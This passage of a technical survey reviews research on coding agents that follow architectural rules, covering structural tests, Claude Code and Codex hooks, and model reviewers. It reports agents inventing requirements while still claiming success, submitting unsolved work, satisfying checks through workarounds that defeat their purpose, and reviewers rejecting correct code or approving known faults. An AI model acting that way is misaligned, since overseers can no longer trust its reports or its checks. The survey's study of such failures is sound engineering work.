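| Model | Bug fixed, no rule given | Bug fixed, rule given | Both satisfied, no rule given | Both satisfied, rule given |
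|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.6 | 74.9 | 41.3 | 52.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 71.6 | 61.7 | 36.3 | 39.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 70.0 | 66.7 | 38.0 | 42.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 15.8 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 4.3 |

With the rule in the prompt, 34% of the repairs that fixed the bug (221 of 644) still broke the rule, compared with about 49% without it. Stating the rule clearly therefore prevents some violations but leaves many. It also seems to have lowered GPT-5.4-mini's bug-fixing rate by nearly ten points. He and colleagues ran each model only once per task, so they treat this trade-off as an observation, not a proven effect.

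He and colleagues kept only cases where a natural-looking repair would break the rule, so the 34% doesn't estimate how often agents break rules in ordinary work. Their rules also all have visible effects, because a test has to detect violations, which excludes the shop's ownership rule. The results by type of rule are the most relevant to architecture. Among the three stronger models, compliance was lowest, at 46% to 63%, for rules that required a fix to cover more than the reported failure. It was also low for rules about releasing resources. In both cases, a repair based only on the broken line is likely to fall short.

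### Instructions about order and priority

Developers also give instructions about how to do the work. The shop's owner might ask the agent to write a failing test for the refund email, then add the feature, and keep the orders interface unchanged even if this makes the code longer. *ANCHOR* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tested such instructions on 358 tasks from 23 projects in eight language groups. Models generated 2,836 individual constraints in ten categories drawn from real developer requests. Three relations link some of these constraints: AND means both must hold, THEN means one must come before the other, and PRIORITY determines which takes precedence if they conflict. An average task has about eight constraints and one or two relations. Rule-based checks and a model judge then assessed the changed code and the record of what the agent did.

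The strongest of 19 set-ups, Claude Opus 4.8 in the scaffold Cline, satisfied 70.1% of the individual constraints and 63.7% of the relations, but it satisfied everything on only 19.0% of tasks. If failures were spread evenly, a system that satisfied 69% of all items would complete a list of this length about 3% of the time, so the failures must cluster in certain tasks. The 19.0% slightly understates performance, because a low-priority constraint counts as failed even when the agent was right to sacrifice it.

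Ordering (THEN) was the hardest relation. Agents satisfied it 46.7% of the time on average, compared with 58.1% for AND and 64.0% for PRIORITY. The true figure for THEN may be lower, because the model judge sometimes accepted steps in the wrong order and agreed with human reviewers less often on order and priority than on simpler items. Agents did best on rules about dependencies (72.4%), security (68.7%) and the permitted scope of changes (66.6%), and worst on reporting what they had done (41.0%). Scope rules are the closest of these to architecture, but an agent can often satisfy them just by leaving other files alone.

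Unlike in Constraint Decay, the constraints barely affected whether the program worked. Zhu and colleagues ran the same agents on the same tasks with and without the constraints. Across the 14 main set-ups, task completion was on average 0.7 points higher with the constraints, and individual changes ranged from −4.1 to +4.5. However, the agents ignored a large share of the constraints, and an ignored constraint does not make the task harder. Zhu and colleagues had also designed each constraint so that it should not block the task.

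### Distraction, harder engineering or weak knowledge

These results have three possible explanations. Extra rules may distract the model from the rest of the task, a program that follows the rules may be harder for anyone to build, or the model may know too little about the tools the rules require.

There is good evidence that models follow rules less reliably as the rules accumulate. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026), 15 models received up to twelve constraints at a time. The chance of satisfying any given constraint started at 72%, and each additional constraint reduced it by about 8% of its value, although the loss ranged from 2% to 28% by model. Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *MTAC-IFBench* that compliance dropped quickly over coding projects with about seven rounds of requests. Rules in the repository's policy file held up better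 than rules in the user's messages, which is another reason to write lasting rules in a file. But later rounds also involve more rules and a larger project, so the length of the session may not be the only cause of the drop.

Forgetting the rules outright seems to be a smaller factor. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined what happens when a scaffold replaces a long conversation with a summary. Agents later broke 7 of the 24 dropped rules that came up again (29%) and 26 of the 137 rules that the summary kept (19%). Chance could explain the difference, and even if it is real, agents still broke about a fifth of the rules that were in the summary.

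These findings fit the skipped steps in ANCHOR better than the broken programs in Constraint Decay. In Constraint Decay, the requirements added only a few sentences to a prompt that already had about 500 lines. The ORM sentence added one more rule to the database requirement but barely lowered performance. If the number of rules were the main cause, that sentence should have lowered performance about as much as the others did. The agents also mostly met the requirements, as far as the verifiers could detect.

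Zhu and colleagues asked a model to label more than 20,000 failures by cause. It attributed 38% to constraints the agent had not noticed, 22% to constraints it had given a low priority, and 5% to a lack of ability. They acknowledge that these labels are guesses from the judge's reasoning. The scaffold also changes what a model notices. GPT-5.4-Mini satisfied 58.5% of all items in the OpenCode scaffold and 30.8% in Cline.

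An agent can also damage a program by misreading a rule. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) gave four coding agents the same rules file and measured how often their code passed hidden tests. The average pass rate fell from 98.2% without the file to 90.9% with it, and nearly all of the loss came from one agent. That agent added a requirement of its own, and its pass rate fell by a third, but it still reported success. The pass rates of the other three, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and OpenCode, each changed by less than 2.5 points. An average loss across agents can therefore come from one agent's misunderstanding, which is not evidence that rules make programs harder to write.

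The most natural explanation for the database effect is that the engineering is harder. A program with a database has more parts that can fail, and agents at level 3 read about three times as much text per run as at level 0 and wrote twice as much. Weak knowledge of tools explains the Fastify default and probably Hono's adapter. But most of the data-layer errors fit both explanations. A wrong join could mean that the query was difficult or that the model doesn't know the database well, and the difference between frameworks could mean that Django is harder for everybody or only for language models. No human developers built the same backends for comparison.

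The published data therefore count against the idea that agents in Constraint Decay failed because they ignored the rules, or simply because there were too many rules. The data don't show whether the agents failed because the engineering was harder or because they knew too little about the framework. An experiment could test this by giving some agents the framework's documentation and others a working data layer. Dente and colleagues propose supplying documentation but did not test it.

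Some structural guidance doesn't hurt test pass rates. In the experiment by Sas and colleagues, the rebuilt libraries passed about as many tests with an architecture document as without one, and the skeletons of Golatkar and colleagues raised pass rates sharply. The document and the skeletons gave the agent part of the solution, while "use PostgreSQL" only adds to what it has to build. A shop owner who needs PostgreSQL will probably get better results by supplying the table definitions and one working query through the orders interface than by stating the requirement alone.

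## Structural tests and hooks that run while the agent works

In the SWE-Gate benchmark, 34% of the repairs that fixed the bug still broke a rule stated in the prompt. A structural test that a hook runs during the session can catch some of these violations while the model can still fix them. According to Anthropic's guide, the reason to use hooks is that the scaffold always carries out the action, whether or not the model would choose to.

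### A structural test for the shop

The script below enforces one rule of the shop's design, that modules may import each other only through their interface files. It is written in JavaScript and needs no extra libraries.

```js
// tools/check-structure.mjs
import { readdirSync, readFileSync } from "node:fs";
import { dirname, join } from "node:path";

const exceptions = ["payments/reports/"]; // old code, being moved
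const errors = [];

for (const file of readdirSync("src", { recursive: true })) {
  if (!file.endsWith(".ts")) continue;
  if (exceptions.some((e) => file.startsWith(e))) continue;
  const code = readFileSync(join("src", file), "utf8");

  for (const [, target] of code.matchAll(/from\s+["'](\.[^"']+)["']/g)) {
    const imported = join(dirname(file), target); // e.g. orders/db
    const here = file.split("/")[0];
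    const there = imported.split("/")[0];
    if (here !== there && !imported.startsWith(`${there}/interface`))
      errors.push(`${file} imports ${imported}. Other modules may import ` +
        `only ${there}/interface.ts. Call a function there, or add one.`);
  }
}
if (errors.length) { console.error(errors.join("\n")); process.exit(2); }
```

The script treats the code as an import graph, with an edge from each file to every file it imports. It ignores edges within a module. An edge between modules must end at an interface file, and the script reports any that doesn't as forbidden. The list of exceptions covers the payments reports, which the shop's instruction file already describes as old code being phased out. Without that list, the test would fail on its first run, before the agent had done anything.

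A real project would probably use an existing framework such as ArchUnit, which does the same for Java and handles the many ways of writing an import. This script misses some imports, such as those made at runtime.

### From an edit to a repair

Claude Code and Codex let a team attach scripts to named events in the agent's loop. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* lists more than thirty events for Claude Code, but this section needs only three.

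| Event | When Claude Code runs the script | Effect of exit code 2 |
|---|---|---|
| PreToolUse | Before a tool call, such as a file edit | Blocks the call |
| PostToolUse | After the call has succeeded | Shows the script's error text to the model, but the edit stays |
| Stop | When the agent has finished responding | Keeps the agent working, with the error text as the reason |

An exit code is the number a program returns when it ends, by convention 0 for success and 1 for failure. Claude Code reserves 2 for blocking and normally lets the agent carry on after a 1. Most test programs return 1 when a test fails, so if a team puts its ordinary test command straight into a Stop hook, the agent will finish anyway. The shop's script returns 2 for this reason.

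The following settings run the script after every edit and again before the agent may finish:

```json
{
  "hooks": {
    "PostToolUse": [{
      "matcher": "Edit|Write",
      "hooks": [{ "type": "command",
        "command": "cd \"$CLAUDE_PROJECT_DIR\" && node tools/check-structure.mjs" }]
    }],
    "Stop": [{
      "hooks": [{ "type": "command",
        "command": "cd \"$CLAUDE_PROJECT_DIR\" && node tools/check-structure.mjs" }]
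    }]
  }
}
```

With these in place, one failure and repair of the refund email might go like this:

1. The agent creates notifications/refund.ts. To find the customer's address, the new file imports a function from orders/db.ts, where the orders module keeps its own queries.
2. The edit succeeds, so Claude Code runs the PostToolUse hook.
3. The script finds the arrow from notifications/refund.ts to orders/db, prints its error and returns 2.
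4. Claude Code leaves the file in place and shows the model the error, which names the file, the rule and the way to fix it.
5. The model opens the orders interface, finds no function for the address and adds getContactEmail. This edit triggers the script again, and the test still fails because refund.ts hasn't changed yet.
6. The model replaces the import in refund.ts, and the test passes.
7. The model returns its final message. Claude Code runs the Stop hook, the test passes again, and the agent finishes.

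The needless error in step 5 is typical, because any change that touches several files may break a rule halfway through, and a hook that runs after every edit reports each temporary violation. A PreToolUse hook would be worse, because it would block the edit and force the agent to work in an order that never breaks the rule. A team could also drop the PostToolUse hook and test only at the end. The tests would run less often, but a mistake could spread to other files before they catch it.

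The Stop hook is the more important of the two because it checks the whole project, however the code was written. The PostToolUse hook above runs only when the agent uses the editing tools, and Anthropic warns that it won't run if a shell command rewrites the same file.

A hook can also fail. If someone moves the script or it takes too long, Claude Code normally continues as if there were no hook. The onFailure setting changes this for some events, but it has no effect on Stop hooks, because the agent can't repair a hook that won't start. A careful team therefore also runs the structural test on its server before merging any change.

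Codex works similarly. According to OpenAI's *Hooks*, the model sees feedback from a PostToolUse hook in place of the tool's normal output. When a Stop hook blocks, Codex turns the reason into a new user prompt. The model may give a rule more weight in a user prompt than in tool output. OpenAI also says that Codex cannot yet intercept every shell command, and that it skips a new or changed hook until the user has reviewed it. Editing the team's hook settings can therefore turn off a check unintentionally. Daniel Vaughan's *Async Hooks and MCP Tool Hooks in Codex CLI v0.148.0* (2026) describes a later addition, hooks that run in the background while the agent continues. These suit logging, but they can't block the agent.

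### A million lines under fixed layers

OpenAI's *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes the same approach at a much larger scale. In late August 2025, a team started an internal product from an empty repository, on the condition that no engineer would write any code by hand. Codex wrote the program, its tests and documentation, and the team's tools. After five months the repository held about a million lines, and three engineers, later seven, had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. People could review these but didn't have to, and other agents did most of the reviewing.

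The team divided each business area into the same six layers: types, configuration, data access, services, runtime and user interface. Dependencies may run through them in only one direction. Anything that several areas share, such as login or telemetry, enters through a single interface. Codex wrote linters for this project that enforce the layers together with structural tests. The linters also check naming, logging and file size. Within those limits the agent has a lot of freedom. For example, it must check the shape of incoming data at the boundary but may choose how.

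The team writes the linters' error messages as repair instructions, because the messages go straight into the model's context. The agent gets the explanation when it breaks a rule, without having to know to look it up, and the text takes up no context in sessions that never break the rule.

The team first put its written guidance in one large AGENTS.md, which left less room for the task in the agent's context and went out of date. The file is now about 100 lines long and points to a folder of design documents, plans and quality grades for each area and layer. Linters check that these documents are current and link to each other. When a written rule isn't enough, the team turns it into a check.

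Despite these measures, the code still drifted because Codex copies the patterns it finds in the repository, including the bad ones. At first the engineers spent every Friday, a fifth of their week, cleaning up what they called "AI slop". To replace this manual cleanup, they wrote down mechanical principles, such as preferring shared utilities to new hand-written helpers. Background Codex tasks now regularly scan for departures from these principles, update the quality grades and open small pull requests with repairs. Most take less than a minute to review and are then merged automatically. The team relies on this cleanup because it lets most changes through with few obstacles, on the view that agents can easily correct problems later.

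This is one team's account, and it has no control group. It doesn't report how often the linters caught something, or compare the code before and after the clean-up agents arrived. Saving the engineers' Fridays is a real benefit, but it doesn't show what state the architecture is in. A scan also finds only violations of principles that someone has listed. Lopopolo writes that nobody yet knows how well the architecture of a system like this holds up over years, and that other projects should not expect the same results without a similar investment.

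Böckeler's *Harness Engineering – first thoughts* (2026) points out that OpenAI has an interest in people believing that AI can maintain code. She also notes that OpenAI's team describes only measures for internal quality and doesn't explain how it verified that the product behaves correctly. She also questions whether the approach would work for older systems. OpenAI's team could require layers from the start, but an old codebase may be so irregular that new checks would produce more alerts than its owners could handle. The list of exceptions in the shop's script is one way to deal with this. It accepts existing violations and blocks new ones, although the exceptions tend to stay unless someone works through them.

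### Turning instruction files into checks

OpenAI's team built its checks specifically for one repository. Sharma (2026), in *ContextCov*, tries to generate them for any project that has an instruction file. The system works in four steps:

1. It splits the file into single instructions and keeps the headings above each one, so that "Use pytest" under "Backend" and "Testing" applies only to backend tests.
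2. A model, GPT-5.2, rewrites each instruction so that it makes sense alone and assigns it to one of four groups: commands the agent may run, patterns in the code, the dependency structure, and design principles that need judgement.
3. For the first three groups, the model writes a small Python program that checks the rule. It leaves the principles as text for a model to judge later.
4. While the agent works, wrappers around commands such as npm refuse the forbidden ones and explain why. The other checks examine the code, either all of it or only the latest changes. A verdict from the model judge produces a warning and doesn't block anything.

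In the first version of the study, from March 2026, Sharma ran this on the instruction files of 723 open-source projects and got 46,316 checks, about 64 per project. All but one of the 34,374 generated programs were valid Python, which shows that they can run but not that they check the right thing. On the projects' existing code, 24% of the checks found at least one violation. The checks reported more than 500,000 violations in total, and 81% of the projects had at least one.

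There is reason to doubt many of these. ContextCov turned 95% of the non-empty pieces of text it found into checks, but instruction files contain many descriptions that don't forbid anything. In one of Sharma's own examples, the file for Visual Studio Code lists four subfolders of a folder called workbench and describes what each contains. ContextCov turns this into a rule that workbench may have no other subfolders. It also deliberately interprets ambiguous instructions strictly. If the instructions are to use the package manager pnpm, ContextCov blocks three other package managers throughout the project. Sharma argues that false alarms are useful because they push developers to write more precisely, but an agent working alone at night can't ask them to clarify.

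In a later version of the study, Claude Opus 4.5 judged 82.8% of 384 sampled violations to be real, so about one in six was a false alarm. This version also included a controlled experiment in which an agent running on GPT-5.2 attempted the 300 issues of SWE-bench Lite under three conditions.

| Condition | Compliance with the rules (%) | Issues resolved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 67.0 | 53.0 |
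| A model critic | 50.3 | 52.3 |
| ContextCov's checks | 88.3 | 57.3 |

The gain in compliance is large, and it came without a drop in working repairs. The agent resolved 13 more issues than with instructions alone, but that difference is less certain because Sharma did not correct the significance tests for making three comparisons.

The compliance figures have two weaknesses. First, ContextCov's own checks scored all three conditions, but only one of the agents could see the results while it worked, so it could raise its score by fixing whatever the checks flagged, including any false alarms. Second, the projects in SWE-bench Lite had no instruction files, so a model wrote them. The experiment therefore shows that an agent will repair what a check flags, but it is weaker evidence that the projects' maintainers would have wanted those repairs.

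### Checking that a planned path exists

The strongest figure in favour of executable rules comes from *CodeSpec* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). On one group of tasks, the agent passed 71.8% of the tests when its design was written as programs, and 43.8% when the same kind of design was written as text.

CodeSpec plans each new feature as a chain of the functions and classes that must work together. For every link, the model must cite a reason from the request and a matching pattern or call in the existing code. CodeSpec then turns each chain into two sets of checks. The architecture checks test whether each part exists, whether neighbouring parts connect as planned, and whether the right data passes between them. The behaviour checks run pieces of the chain and test their outputs, edge cases and changes of state. The agent keeps writing code and running both sets until everything passes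 or its budget runs out.

Wang and colleagues tested this on FeatureBench, where a typical task has a description of 4,800 words and needs about 800 lines of code. The table shows how removing parts of the method affected results on the smallest set of 30 tasks, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the model.

| Version | Tests passed (%) | Tasks fully solved | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 62.6 | 7 | $0.09 |
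| Architecture checks only | 64.0 | 6 | $0.13 |
| Behaviour checks only | 66.6 | 7 | $0.16 |
| Both | 70.7 | 9 | $0.18 |

Across all 30 tasks, the gain is eight points, at twice the cost. The architecture checks add 1.4 points on their own and 4.1 points on top of the behaviour checks. Each of these scores has a standard deviation of five or six points, so the gains from the architecture checks could easily be chance.

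The 28-point gap applies to only some of the 30 tasks, those with instructions of 3,000 to 5,000 words. Below 3,000 words, the versions with programs and with text scored about the same. A larger benefit on harder tasks is plausible, since the agent has to track a long plan along with everything else in its context, while a failing check points to one missing link. Wang and colleagues also found gaps of 14 to 15 points on sessions of more than 200 turns. But the 28-point gap comes from the most favourable slice of a small sample, so it doesn't measure the general advantage of executable specifications.

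On the larger sets of 100 and 200 tasks, CodeSpec passed 55.0% and 49.9% of the tests, about four to five points more than the next best agent. Wang and colleagues write that it also fully solved the most tasks on both sets, but on the set of 100 they report 24 solved tasks for the simple scaffold Mini-SWE-Agent and 17 for CodeSpec. The 24 may be a misprint, because the same scaffold solved only 25 tasks on the set of 200.

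These numbers don't measure the quality of the architecture, because the tests check only behaviour. The method is still interesting for architecture because its checks require certain connections rather than forbidding them, as the shop's script does. A CodeSpec-style check that refund.ts calls getContactEmail would fail if the agent had queried the orders table instead, which the script can't detect. Writing such a check requires knowing in advance which call belongs there. In CodeSpec, the same model chooses the call and writes the code, so a mistake in the plan can carry over into the check.

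### Rules that a program can't see

The shop's script would pass the shortcut that has run through the whole example:

```ts
const row = await db.query(
  "SELECT email FROM orders WHERE id = $1", [orderId]);
```

The query imports nothing from orders, so the import graph contains no dependency for a test to forbid. Sharma finds the same problem in Visual Studio Code's instruction file, which tells components not to use each other's storage keys. A test of the import graph can't detect violations of this rule, because a storage key is only a piece of text.

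The shop can add a second rule that looks for the table's name. These lines go inside the outer loop of the script, after it has read the file:

```js
  if (!file.startsWith("orders/") &&
      /\b(from|join|into|update)\s+orders\b/i.test(code))
    errors.push(`${file} queries the orders table. Only the orders ` +
      `module may do that. Call orders/interface.ts instead.`);
```

This catches the query above. It also wrongly flags comments such as "remove cancelled items from orders", and it misses queries that an object-relational mapper builds or that reach the table through a database view. It is more reliable to give each module its own database account with access only to its own tables. The shortcut then fails as soon as it runs, provided the tests use a real database with the same permissions.

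Of the 21,053 architectural checks that ContextCov generated, 57% needed a model's judgement because no program could decide them. The model judge found a violation for only 3% of its rules, while the programs found one for 29% of the rules about dependencies. Developers may follow their design principles far better than their dependency rules, the programs may raise too many false alarms, or the judge may miss many violations. Sharma's figures don't show which explanation is right. Even a perfect dependency checker only compares the code with a given division into modules, so it can't determine whether payments and orders, for example, should be separate modules.

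Agents also sometimes satisfy a check without serving its purpose, as a setup guide from the company Proxify warns.

### Wrong rules and long loops

A hook enforces a bad rule as firmly as a good one. When a written instruction is out of date, the agent can weigh it against the code and may point out the conflict. A Stop hook gives the agent much less room to depart from the rule. If a hook enforced both of the conflicting rules discussed earlier, that modules may communicate only by events and that only the orders module may read its table, the agent could not finish until it found a workaround. It might keep a second copy of every address in the notifications module, which could be worse than breaking one of the rules.

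Old violations can also hold up small changes. In the project mentioned earlier that had 107 imports of a banned library, a hook that checked all the code would stop the agent from finishing a one-line fix until it had removed all of them. ContextCov can avoid this by checking only the latest changes. Teams should also run a new rule over the existing code before they let it block anything. A rule that fails in dozens of places is more likely to need an exception or a correction than immediate fixes by the agent.

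Repair loops also cost money, because every extra round sends the whole conversation to the model again. CodeSpec's checks doubled the cost per task with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. With GPT-5.4-mini, CodeSpec cost $1.30 per task against $0.70 for plain Codex and scored three points higher on the tests.

The safeguards against endless loops are also limited. Claude Code ends the turn if Stop hooks have sent the agent back eight times in a row, but the count resets whenever the model calls a tool. Every attempted repair is a tool call, so an agent that keeps trying and failing never reaches the limit. It is safer for the script to count failures itself. After three, for example, it could record the unresolved error where a person will see it and let the agent stop. The same test on the server will still block the merge.

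## Self-review and separate reviewer agents

An agent can pass every check in the shop's script and still defeat the design. Suppose the script rejects the refund email because notifications queries the orders table, and the agent responds by adding this function to the orders interface:

```ts
// orders/interface.ts
export function findOrders(where: string) {
  return db.query(`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE ${where}`);
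}
```

Notifications now calls findOrders with the order number as the condition and takes the email column from the result. It imports only the interface file and names no table. Separate database accounts don't stop it, because the orders module runs the query. But notifications still depends on the orders table's columns, so refund emails will fail when contact details move to a new table. A reviewer who knows the purpose of the ownership rule could spot this by reading the code. Few teams can have a person read every change an agent makes, so many ask a model to do it.

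### Four ways to review a change

Model review can mean any of four set-ups, which differ mainly in what the reviewer knows.

| Set-up | Steps | What the reviewer has to go on |
|---|---|---|
| The agent runs its own program | It starts the backend, refunds a test order and reads the resulting email | Everything in its session, plus the program's real output |
| The agent rereads its own change | It looks through the changed lines and fixes what it finds | Everything in its session, including its reasons for writing the code that way |
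| A fresh model instance reviews | The scaffold opens a new session with the request, the changed lines and a checklist, then collects the findings | The code and the written rules, but none of the writer's reasoning |
| Writer and reviewer alternate | The writer revises the code in response to the findings, and the reviewer reads each new version until it accepts one or the rounds run out | The code and the rules, usually with its earlier findings and sometimes the writer's replies |

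Running the program is the only set-up that always produces new evidence, but the evidence is only about behaviour. Running the findOrders version would show that it sends the right email to the right address. The demonstration runs in *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* showed that agents also differ in whether they run the program. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a model that submitted work in 100% of its trials on 50 tasks, although an outside check found that it had solved only 44%.

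An agent that rereads its change also rereads its own story about it. In this case, the story is that a test failed, the agent added a function to the interface, and the test passed. That makes findOrders look like a successful repair. A fresh instance sees only a function that lets any caller read any column. A checklist for the shop might ask:

- Does any module outside orders depend on the names of columns in the orders table?
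- Does each new interface function return only what its caller needs?
- Does the change keep a second copy of data that another module owns?
- Does the refund still go through if the mail server is down?

The first two questions catch findOrders, and the third catches a workaround that no import test can detect. The reviewer should answer each question separately and quote the lines that support the answer, since model judges do better on narrow questions than on overall marks. It also needs access to the rest of the project, because the changed lines alone don't show whether orders already offers a suitable function.

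### Fresh sessions and old ones

The best evidence for starting a new session comes from *More Rounds, More Noise* (Song, 2026), which builds on an earlier experiment with the same 30 pieces of work. These were ten pieces of code, ten technical documents and ten presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. Song scored reviews with F1, which combines the share of errors a reviewer found with the share of its findings that were real. In the earlier experiment, review in a fresh session scored 28.6%, against 24.6% for review in the session that produced the work (p = 0.008). Reviewing twice in the original session scored 21.7%.

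A gain of four points is modest, and two thirds of the material was not code. The direction of the effect is consistent with other research that Song cites, in which models failed to correct errors in their own output but corrected identical errors when the text came from an outside source. Starting a new session takes little effort, so even a small gain may justify it.

### Reviewers that reject correct code

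A fresh reviewer can also find faults that don't exist. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) paired a correct solution with a buggy one for each of more than 700 short programming tasks. Five models read the task description and one solution and judged, without running the code, whether it met the requirement. The prompts asked for a yes or no alone, with an explanation, or with an explanation and a corrected version. The table shows the percentage of correct HumanEval solutions that each model rejected.

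| Model | Yes or no | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2 | 58.5 | 73.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2 | 34.1 | 36.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6 | 23.2 | 34.1 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9 | 31.1 | 48.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3 | 86.6 | 84.1 |

Asking for more explanation mostly made the models stricter and did not make their judgements more accurate overall. GPT-4o accepted 2.4% of the buggy solutions with the short prompt and none with the longest one, but its rejections of correct code nearly tripled.

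How much these errors matter depends on how many changes are correct. If 80 out of 100 are, a reviewer with Claude Sonnet 4.5's error rates under the longest prompt would reject about 29 correct changes and all or nearly all of the 20 faulty ones, so most of its rejections would be wrong. These rates come from tests of older models on single functions, and Jin and Chen concede that some rejections may reflect a different but plausible reading of the task. Newer models may do better, but a team should measure its reviewer's error rates before letting it block changes.

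Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 false rejections by the reason the model gave. In nearly half, the model claimed the logic was wrong, often without giving an input that would show the error. In another 14% it invented a requirement, and in 12% it misread one. Complaints about style were rare. Invented requirements are a particular risk for architecture, because a coding agent that follows them will build things nobody asked for, such as a general messaging system for one refund email.

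Even when models correctly rejected code, they often misdiagnosed the bug. They described the symptom correctly in more than 90% of these cases, but identified the type of bug in only 38% to 75%, depending on the model and the benchmark. Models also sometimes gave verdicts that contradicted their explanations. When Gemini 2.0 Flash contradicted itself, it usually approved the code while listing defects, so a scaffold that reads only the verdict would miss those defects.

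To reduce false rejections, Jin and Chen added a filter that runs whenever a model rejects code and proposes a fix:

1. It runs the original and the fixed code on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o wrote from the task description.
2. If both versions pass and behave the same, the fix was unnecessary, and the filter changes the verdict to acceptance.
3. If only the original passes, the filter also accepts the original.
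4. If only the fix passes, the rejection stands.
5. If both fail, the model judges again with the failed tests in view, for up to two rounds.

On HumanEval, the average false rejection rate across the five models fell from 54.8% to 16.3%, while the share of buggy code accepted barely rose. Part of this drop comes from the experiment's design, because the benchmark's tests determine which solutions count as correct. A team reviewing new code does not have such a complete set of tests.

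The filter would wrongly reject structural fixes in a design review. If the reviewer rejects findOrders and proposes getContactEmail, both versions send the same email, so the filter would treat the fix as unnecessary and accept findOrders. CONTRA's filter for clarifying questions has the same flaw. Jin and Chen also recommend that a reviewer cite the exact requirement and give a concrete counterexample, advice that does apply to design review. For a structural fault, the counterexample is a plausible later change, such as moving contact details to another table, which would break notifications.

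### Reviewing the same work again

Because one review can miss errors, Song tested whether a second one helps. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed the 30 pieces of work with planted errors, either reading each piece once or getting a second round with different information. Each piece had five errors to find, and the figures are averages per piece.

| Review | Errors found | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
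| One fresh review | 2.64 | 5.23 | 0.376 |
| Second round with its own questions | 2.96 | 9.17 | 0.293 |
| Second round with questions and the author's answers | 3.03 | 8.47 | 0.303 |
| Second round with no information from the first | 3.10 | 9.70 | 0.263 |

The second round, in which the reviewer saw the author's answers, found about one new error for every nine new false alarms. A single review also scored best on the ten code samples alone. Song blames the pressure to report something new after the reviewer has already found the easy errors. In pilot tests, reviewers also began criticising the author's answers instead of the work.

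The scoring exaggerates the gap somewhat, because Song counts a repeated finding against the reviewer, although a scaffold could merge duplicates. If duplicates are removed, a rough recalculation from the averages gives about 0.41 for one review and 0.35 to 0.37 for two, so one review still scores higher. A program matched the findings to the planted errors, so a real flaw that Song had not planted would also count as a false alarm.

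For the alternating set-up, the more important limit of Song's results is that the work did not change between rounds, whereas a writer's revisions give the second review something new to examine. The results are therefore a reason to avoid asking a model to keep searching the same code, but they provide little evidence about checking a repair. A sensible loop would use the second round to check whether the writer fixed each listed finding and whether the repair broke anything on the checklist. In the shop example, the reviewer would confirm that getContactEmail has replaced findOrders and then stop.

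### Separate writer and evaluator agents

Anthropic used the alternating set-up to build whole applications over several hours. One of its engineers had noticed that agents confidently praised their own work even when it was mediocre, and found it much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make a writer critical of itself. The first version worked like this:

1. A planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a product specification. It avoids detailed technical design, because a mistake there would spread into the code.
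2. Before each stage, called a sprint, the writer proposes what it will build and how to verify it. The evaluator reviews the proposal, and the two exchange files until they agree on a contract.
3. The writer builds the feature and checks its own work.
4. The evaluator clicks through the running application as a user would, and also tests its routes and database.
5. It grades product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any grade falls below its threshold, the sprint fails and the writer gets detailed feedback.

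The engineer compared this system with a single agent, both running Claude Opus 4.5, on a request for a video game maker. The full system's games responded to the player and the single agent's did not, but the full system cost more than 20 times as much. The comparison doesn't isolate what the evaluator contributed, because each was run only once and the planner had also turned the request into 16 features.

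The evaluator needed a lot of tuning. Early versions found real problems, rated them as minor and approved the work anyway. Over several rounds, the engineer read the logs, looked for judgements that differed from their own and rewrote the prompt. Even then, the evaluator missed bugs in features it had not explored thoroughly.

With Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's engineer dropped the sprints and moved the evaluation to the end of the build. On a music production program, which took about four hours and $124, the first review found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline, and the second found that the record button didn't record. The second round was useful here, unlike in Song's experiment, probably because the code had changed and the evaluator could use the program. The engineer concludes that an evaluator is worth its cost only on tasks that the model can't do reliably alone.

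This is one company's account of its own models, and it is mostly about whether the applications worked. Code quality was one of the four grades, but the account includes no measurement of the code's structure. In related experiments on web page design, the code tended to grow more complex over 5 to 15 rounds as the writer responded to feedback with more ambitious solutions, and the engineer regularly preferred a middle version to the last one. A loop that reviews architecture should therefore keep every version, and its checklist should include whether a simpler design would do.

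### Evidence on design review

Direct tests of design review are rarer than tests with planted bugs or broken buttons, and the closest one here is *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations* (2026). It used 980 architecture decision records from 109 GitHub projects. One model read each record and looked for code that violated the decision, and three other models checked its reasoning. The conference version, *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Design Rules Violations*, reports substantial agreement among the models and strong accuracy when the decision was explicit and visible in the code. The models were less accurate on implicit decisions and on those that depended on how a team deploys the system.

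The shop's ownership rule belongs to the easier group because a model can compare it directly with the code. A decision that payments must keep running while the team updates notifications is harder to check, because the evidence may be in server settings that the reviewer never sees. The study found that models can often tell whether code follows a recorded decision, but it didn't test whether they can judge the decision itself. It also doesn't show that review improves a design, because no agent repaired the code afterward.

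The review-response tasks in *OmniCode* (Sonwane, Tu and colleagues, 2026) test whether coding agents can act on a review. Each of the 287 tasks gives an agent a problem, a failed patch and a review of that patch, and the project's tests check whether its revision works. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the reviews after seeing the correct patch. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 67.9% of the Python tasks. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the best scores in Java (44.3%) and C++ (22.7%). Claude scored lower than DeepSeek in both languages, partly because it often ran out of its $2 budget.

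Sonwane and colleagues also compared agents with and without a review on the same problems. In Java, 15 problems were solvable only with the review and 4 only without it. In Python the counts were 22 and 20, which is no real difference, even though the reviewer knew the answer. The agents with a review started from a failed patch, which may have misled some of them.

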